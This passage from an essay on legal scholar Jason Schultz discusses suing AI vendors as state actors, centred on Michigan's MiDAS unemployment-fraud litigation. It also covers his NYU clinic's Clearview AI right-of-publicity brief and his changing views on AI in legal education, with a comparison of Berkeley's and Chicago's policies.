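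*Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982) shows the limits of entwinement. Nursing home patients objected to decisions to transfer or discharge them. The state had designed the form on which doctors certified what care a patient needed, but the Supreme Court found no state action because the doctors made the decisions. Crawford and Schultz conclude that setting standards is not enough to establish state action. They want courts to treat certain AI vendors like the prison doctor in *West* rather than the nursing homes in *Blum*.

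But in *Blum* the state provided the form and private doctors made the decision, while in most AI disputes a vendor provides something like the form and an official decides. *Blum* therefore does not rule out their theory, though its emphasis on who made the decision should help any vendor whose product only advises.

Crawford and Schultz see this problem in criminal cases, where a judge who receives a risk score still chooses the sentence, so compulsion is harder to show. They also say more facts would be needed about how closely the makers of these assessments work with courts.

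### Why sue the vendor at all?

Crawford and Schultz argue that suing only the agency gives the vendor too little reason to prevent harm, even though an agency that loses in court can demand a repair or switch to another company. In *West*, the Supreme Court worried that states could avoid the Constitution by contracting out their duties, and personal liability gave prison doctors a reason to be careful. A judge also cannot order a company to fix its software if the company is not in the case. In Houston, no district employee could explain or correct the scores.

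Making the vendor a defendant would also help plaintiffs overcome secrecy. Companies regularly hand over confidential technical information in lawsuits, under court orders that limit who can see it. Plaintiffs could then examine how a system worked without relying on the agency's knowledge of it.

Crawford and Schultz exclude operating systems, word processors and web browsers from their theory, and a footnote also exempts general-purpose AI. That exemption matters much more now than in 2019. If an agency uses a general-purpose model to assess whether a benefits claim is fraudulent, the model's output may be the kind of judgment that worries them, yet the model's developer would seem to be exempt. A contractor that built a fraud detection service around the model, however, might not be exempt.

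Their argument also depends on how few other remedies exist. They accept that there would be less reason to call vendors state actors if regulators or victims could pursue the companies under other laws. In Michigan, the judge dismissed the state tort claims against the companies, which left only the constitutional claims.

### How the Michigan case ended

The 2018 ruling in *Cahoo* was encouraging for Crawford and Schultz but preliminary, because it came on a motion to dismiss. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a claim.

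In January 2019, the Sixth Circuit refused the agency officials immunity on the due process claim. It also rejected their attempt to blame the computer, observing that "MiDAS did not create itself." The court did not address the vendors, who were not part of that appeal.

Evidence gathered afterward complicated the idea that the agency did not understand its own system. In December 2020, the Eastern District of Michigan, ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence." The system ran on logic trees, which are sets of yes-or-no rules. One rule treated failure to answer the questionnaire as fraud. FAST wrote the code, but an agency manager testified that the agency alone controlled the rules. CSG had recommended income spreading and urged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud, but had also recommended that a human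 examiner review the system's decisions. Michigan looks more like a case of shared responsibility than one like Houston's, where officials did not understand a vendor's product.

In 2021, the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* again rejected the argument by FAST and CSG that they were not state actors. SAS was no longer a defendant by then. The judge found enough evidence for a jury to find that the two companies had helped cause the harm, so they stayed in the case. He rejected FAST's defense that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith, partly because Michigan law already required agency representatives to examine claims. This ruling supports Crawford and Schultz better than the one they cited because it came after the parties had exchanged evidence.

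By then, though, the lawsuit had shrunk considerably. The judge had refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone accused through MiDAS, and one of the original five had lost his claim. In June 2023, the Sixth Circuit granted the last two officials qualified immunity in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The four remaining plaintiffs had not been receiving benefits when the system flagged them. The state took their money or denied them new benefits months or years later, after sending notices and offering an appeal. The majority said no earlier case clearly established that this was unconstitutional. One judge dissented, arguing that the injury occurred when the agency made its finding and that a jury should decide whether the notices were adequate.

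The court did not decide whether the vendors were state actors, noting only that claims against two private defendants "remain pending." It also did not decide whether Michigan had violated due process. But its account of the notices and appeals must have weakened the plaintiffs' position, because a state actor is liable under Section 1983 only if there was a violation.

The four plaintiffs dropped their claims against the companies in January 2024 (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*). The settlement was worth $180,000, InsuranceNewsNet reported in *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. FAST said the plaintiffs had conceded that it was not responsible for any of the harm, and both companies said they would have won at trial. Because the case settled, no appeals court will rule in it on the vendors' status, and no later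 decision seems to have resolved the question.

The state paid far more in total. Later that month, a judge approved the agency's settlement with a larger group of claimants (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). More than 3,000 people were to share $20 million, according to Bridge Michigan. The case had gone to the Michigan Supreme Court twice, and in 2022 the court allowed the claimants to seek damages from the agency under the state constitution. So claimants can sometimes make the government pay, even if federal law makes it difficult. However, the settlement took almost nine years and did nothing to make the vendors more careful.

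### What worries Schultz now

Schultz told Singh in an August 2026 interview that full automation at scale and autonomous weapons worried him most. MiDAS was an early and fairly crude example of full automation. For almost two years, the agency could seize a claimant's tax refund because of a mismatch in the records without anyone there looking at the file.

Schultz did not return to the state action doctrine in that answer, and the doctrine would be little help with autonomous weapons. Section 1983 covers people acting under state authority, not companies working for the federal government. That excludes military suppliers and one of the essay's examples, Palantir's software for immigration enforcement. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to allow similar constitutional claims for damages against federal contractors.

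## The NYU clinic and the training of lawyers who use AI

Schultz also makes his arguments in court briefs, which he writes with students at NYU's Technology Law and Policy Clinic. His views on AI in legal education draw on the clinic, where he can see what students learn from doing the work themselves.

### How the clinic works

Students take on a client's problem in an area such as privacy, copyright or cybersecurity and learn the law they need to solve it. Schultz told Singh that he then goes over their work with them in person. Besides litigation, their work includes reports on drug prices and a guide to a statute that lets the US government use patented inventions without the owner's permission, according to press coverage collected by NYU Law. Many matters involve researchers or activists, such as PrEP4All, which fought a patent extension on an HIV drug.

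Lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) help teach the clinic. NYU Law lists Nate Freed Wessler, a deputy director of the ACLU's Speech, Privacy, and Technology Project, as an adjunct professor in the clinic. He argued *Carpenter v. United States*, the 2018 case in which the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's phone location records. An older NYU Law staff page lists two other ACLU lawyers, Ben Wizner and Brett Max Kaufman, among past teachers. The clinic's press list includes the ACLU's 2018 attempt to unseal a court ruling on wiretapping Facebook Messenger, so students have probably worked on ACLU cases.

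Technology clinics began with Berkeley students who wanted a client of their own, but Schultz credits Pamela Samuelson with much of what the clinics did next. She wrote about problems before most courts had faced them and pointed out who had no lawyer in those disputes. Clinics then represented those people.

His most memorable example is a lawsuit over garage door openers. A 1998 statute restricts tools for breaking digital locks, even when people want them for a lawful purpose. Samuelson warned in 1999 that the law went too far. Chamberlain, which made garage door openers, later used it to sue Skylink, which sold universal remotes. Berkeley's clinic filed briefs for Consumers Union, arguing that people who buy an opener should be free to choose the remote. Chamberlain lost because opening your own garage does not infringe copyright.

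Schultz brought this approach to NYU. One of his first projects there was an amicus brief in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank*, a case about patents on using a computer to ensure that both sides of a financial trade meet their obligations. The students drew on Samuelson's 1990 article against software patents and on research by other scholars. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that implementing an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable. Dozens of others filed briefs, so it is hard to tell how much the students' brief mattered. But the decision has helped defendants defeat far more software patents than EFF could have challenged one at a time.

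The clinic also won a case with a clinic at Yale, representing Charles Seife, an NYU journalism professor, and Peter Lurie, a former official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A 2007 law requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to publish their results. The health department had excused trials that ended before January 2017 if the product was approved only later. Seife and Lurie sued, arguing that the law contained no such exception, and a federal judge in New York agreed in February 2020. The ruling covered about ten years of missing results. Enforcement took longer. In April 2021, the press reported that the FDA might fine a company for the first time.

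### Clearview AI and the right of publicity

The clinic's best-documented AI case is about Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to police. Steven Renderos, three other individuals and two activist groups sued the company in California state court. They said Clearview had taken their photos from the internet without consent and exposed them to retaliation for criticizing the police and immigration authorities.

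The clinic filed an amicus brief for 24 scholars, including Kate Crawford and Shoshana Zuboff, who is known for her work on surveillance by technology companies. *Amici Curiae Brief of Science, Legal, and Technology Scholars* (Schultz and Dincer, 2022) focused on one of the plaintiffs' claims, the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name, face or other signs of identity. In California, a plaintiff must show that the defendant used their identity without consent, gained some advantage from it and caused an injury.

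Clearview copied billions of photos and used software to turn each face into a list of numbers describing its features. When a police officer uploads a photo of a stranger, the software converts that face too, looks for similar lists, and shows the matching photos with links to where they appeared. Schultz and Dincer counted the copying, the training of the software, the search and the display as uses of people's identities.

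Clearview replied that most of this happens in a "black box" that no human sees. The brief argued that what matters under the law is how a company used someone's identity, not whether a human saw it. The use need not involve the person's face. In the 1990s a federal appeals court let the game show host Vanna White sue Samsung over an advertisement showing a robot in a wig and gown next to a letter board.

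The brief also argued that posting a photo online is not consent to facial recognition. It cited a case brought by the rock band No Doubt, which had agreed to let animated versions of its members play its songs in a video game. The court allowed the band to sue when the game had them play other people's songs.

Advantage was easy to show because the product's value comes from the faces. Injury was harder to show because one ordinary person's face is worth almost nothing on the market, so the claim depends mostly on the loss of control. A 2021 ruling also went against the brief's theory. A federal judge in California held that the right applies when a company uses someone's identity to advertise a separate product, not when the identity is part of the product. Schultz and Dincer called this a mistake and pointed to a California case about T-shirts with drawings of the Three Stooges, in which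 customers were buying the likeness.

*The Right of Publicity* (Schultz, 2023) develops the argument into a way to regulate face databases in general. Schultz sees Clearview as the latest in a long line of businesses that used new technology to exploit ordinary people's images. In 1905, for example, Georgia's highest court ruled for a man whose photographer had sold his portrait to an insurance company for a newspaper advertisement.

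Schultz suggests that each search could violate the rights of everyone in the database, since the software has to compare the new face with all of theirs. If courts awarded damages on that basis, no company could afford to run a large face database without consent, which would be much closer to a ban than to ordinary regulation.

The article is largely compatible with his defense of Google Books, though the two may seem at odds. Google's search tool did not sell the authors' expression, whereas Clearview sells identity, which the right of publicity protects. His argument is weaker for faces used only to train the software and never shown to a customer, because they are more like Google's books.

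### The free speech objection

Clearview's main defense was the First Amendment. It asked the court to dismiss the case under California's anti-SLAPP law, which protects people from weak lawsuits that target their speech on public issues. It said its app identified suspected criminals, such as child sex traffickers and people who attacked the US Capitol. More broadly, the photos were already public, and a right to stop people from analyzing public photos could also be used against a journalist trying to identify a soldier in a video of a massacre.

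Schultz and Dincer answered that even if showing a match to the police is speech, that does not excuse the earlier copying and training. They added that Clearview could hardly claim to be joining a public debate while keeping its methods secret. In his article, Schultz also draws on a 1977 Supreme Court decision that the First Amendment did not protect a television station that broadcast a human cannonball's entire act on the news. Schultz does not want to stop journalists from showing people's faces, and his framework, according to the abstract, takes account of protected news reporting.

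The line between earlier conduct and later speech is less clear than the brief suggests. Reporters also gather and sort material before they publish, and the Constitution protects some of that work. Clearview's commercial purpose is a better reason to treat it differently, and it was the one that persuaded the courts.

On November 18, 2022, the trial court refused to dismiss the suit, according to the case page *Renderos et al v Clearview et al (Facial Recognition Surveillance)*. Clearview's lawyer Floyd Abrams said in Biometric Update's *Biometric data privacy complaint against Clearview proceeds after motions rejected* that parts of the ruling conflicted with the First Amendment. Clearview appealed and lost on May 22, 2025. Bloomberg Law (2025) reported that the appeals court stressed Clearview's commercial purpose and its requirement that customers keep results confidential.

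This was a limited victory for Schultz's theory because the court was deciding whether the anti-SLAPP law applied, not whether Clearview had violated anyone's right of publicity. The plaintiffs did not seem to dispute that giving search results to police could be speech, according to a passage of the opinion quoted in Biometric Update's *Clearview AI data harvesting not protected speech, says California appeals court*. The opinion is also unpublished, so it does not bind other California courts.

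In a separate federal case, a judge allowed similar publicity claims to proceed, and the case ended in a settlement that would give the people affected a 23% stake in Clearview. The stake would pay them for the use of their faces only if the company does well.

### "The Legal Imitation Game"

In *The Legal Imitation Game* (2024), Jake Karr and Schultz argued that generative AI is incompatible with clinical legal education. Karr, then a fellow at NYU Law, later became the clinic's deputy director. He and Schultz prepared the essay for a symposium in November 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old.

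They worried that AI imitates the way lawyers write without doing the reasoning, and that students would believe it anyway because people tend to trust machines. They compared AI to ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. Some users believed ELIZA understood them, even though it mostly turned their statements back into questions.

Karr and Schultz then asked whether AI helps clinics meet their aims, one of which is to prepare students for practice. A student who has AI write a brief misses what they would have learned from the analysis and redrafting. Prompting might soon be an obsolete skill, and employers could teach it if necessary. They accepted that students can learn from AI summaries of cases, but no more than from Westlaw or Wikipedia.

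Clinics also try to make students notice injustice in the legal system, including any they contribute to as lawyers. On this point, Karr and Schultz objected to the AI industry itself, because a few rich companies control the technology, it consumes a lot of energy and water, and it has relied on poorly paid workers to filter out disturbing material. They wanted students to discuss these problems but didn't think students needed to use AI on a client's case to do so.

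Karr and Schultz's last objection was that AI gives confident answers without asking what the client wants or how the client sees the problem. Clinics teach students to treat a client as a partner who helps make the decisions.

That objection is much weaker now that chatbots often ask questions and can help a student prepare for a client interview. The essay also said that cheap or transparent alternatives to the big companies' models were unlikely any time soon, but developers have since released many capable models that anyone can download. The point about learning holds up much better because it does not depend on AI being bad at law. It may even get stronger as AI improves, since a student with an excellent AI draft has less reason to struggle through their own.

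### AI supervision

As of August 2026, Schultz thought most law students would need to know how to supervise AI by the time they graduate, directing and checking its legal work as a senior lawyer does a junior's. For example, a public defender who has filed the same kind of motion a thousand times could have AI draft the next ten and then review them. But the reviewer has to know the law well enough to tell competent work from negligent.

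He would therefore test students twice. They would first take an exam without AI, on a laptop with software that blocks other programs and the internet. If the software proved unreliable, the school could hand out its own laptops. He is wary of returning to handwritten exams, because most of his students are not used to writing by hand and a three-hour exam might take them nine hours. Professors could also question students aloud and compare their answers with their written work.

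In the other test, students might have three hours to write a memo using any AI model they like, and the school would pay for it. They would hand in their chats with the model, and perhaps 5 or 10 percent of the grade would depend on how well they used it. Students would get no extra credit for working without AI, so nobody would gain by hiding that they had used it. Schultz says NYU is introducing this combination of tests.

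The chats may be weak evidence of supervision, though. A student could work everything out with one model and then stage an impressive conversation with another. Giving students a draft with planted errors would be a more direct test.

Schultz has changed his mind about whether law schools should teach students to use AI. In their 2024 essay, he and Karr wrote that teaching prompting could waste a clinic's limited time. Schultz now wants schools to offer AI training, pay for access and grade the results. He and Karr also wrote that lawyers can check a citation but "can never know" whether the reasoning behind an AI answer is good. He now says a competent supervisor can manage the risk. They expected AI to make access to legal help more unequal, but he is now more hopeful that it can help overworked public interest lawyers.

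Schultz still thinks students retain almost nothing from work they hand over to AI. Students in his clinic may use it if they can answer his questions about the result. A few could not, and he says those meetings were awkward. The essay promised skepticism only until someone proved the technology's educational value and "ethical integrity." Schultz did not tell Singh that anyone had done so, and he did not return to the essay's concerns about energy or labor. Employers' demand for AI skills seems to have influenced him more than any new evidence about teaching.

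### Berkeley and Chicago

By contrast, Berkeley's law school, where Schultz studied and taught, announced a policy on May 21, 2026 that bans most AI use by its 1,120 students, according to California Courts Newsroom's *UC Berkeley Law School bans most AI use following plagiarism issues* (2026). Students may not use AI in exams or to outline, draft, edit, translate or check the grammar of work for credit. They can use it to find sources, described in the policy as a "limited purpose" and quoted in UCLA Faculty Association's *AI Ban at Berkeley Law* (2026).

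Schultz told Singh that Berkeley had "essentially banned" AI and was putting its head in the sand. "Essentially banned" is a fair description of the default rule, but he left out important exceptions. Professors can opt out, and the ban does not apply to courses that teach students to use AI. The policy also says that future lawyers may need to use AI "fluently," which JURIST's *Law School AI Bans Teach Exactly the Wrong Lesson* acknowledges while arguing against the policy.

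Berkeley's reasoning is also close to Schultz's. According to an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *UC Berkeley Law School Cracks Down on AI* (2026), students need to learn to analyze cases and argue well, because otherwise they will not recognize a good argument from AI. Schultz says the same about supervisors. He and Berkeley disagree mainly about take-home work, which Berkeley wants students to do themselves unless a professor decides otherwise.

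Schultz thinks such a ban makes students lie, because each assumes the others are using AI and nobody wants a worse grade for being the only honest one. Daniel Linna of Northwestern predicts in Daily Journal's *Berkeley Law School adopts sweeping restrictions on student AI use* that schools will enforce bans unfairly. Both concerns are good reasons not to forbid grammar checks, which are hard to detect and do little harm.

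But students hide AI use for other reasons too. Schultz has watched some secretly stream lectures to a chatbot so they could read out its answers if called on. They presumably did not want to look unprepared, and permission to use AI on assignments would not change that. His own plan also strictly bans AI during the first exam. That ban is easier to enforce than Berkeley's because everyone is in the same room.

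Schultz prefers Chicago's approach, which he describes as limiting AI in the first year, with oral exams to check written work and no devices in class. William Hubbard, a deputy dean there, told the Daily Journal that Chicago's policy was far more permissive than Berkeley's. It forbids AI in exams and bars students from presenting AI's work as their own, but allows grammar correction and some other help. Hubbard was describing the school's general policy, so the first-year limits may be separate rules. Either way, Chicago gives students much more freedom on assignments than Berkeley does, and Schultz is right to treat the two schools differently.
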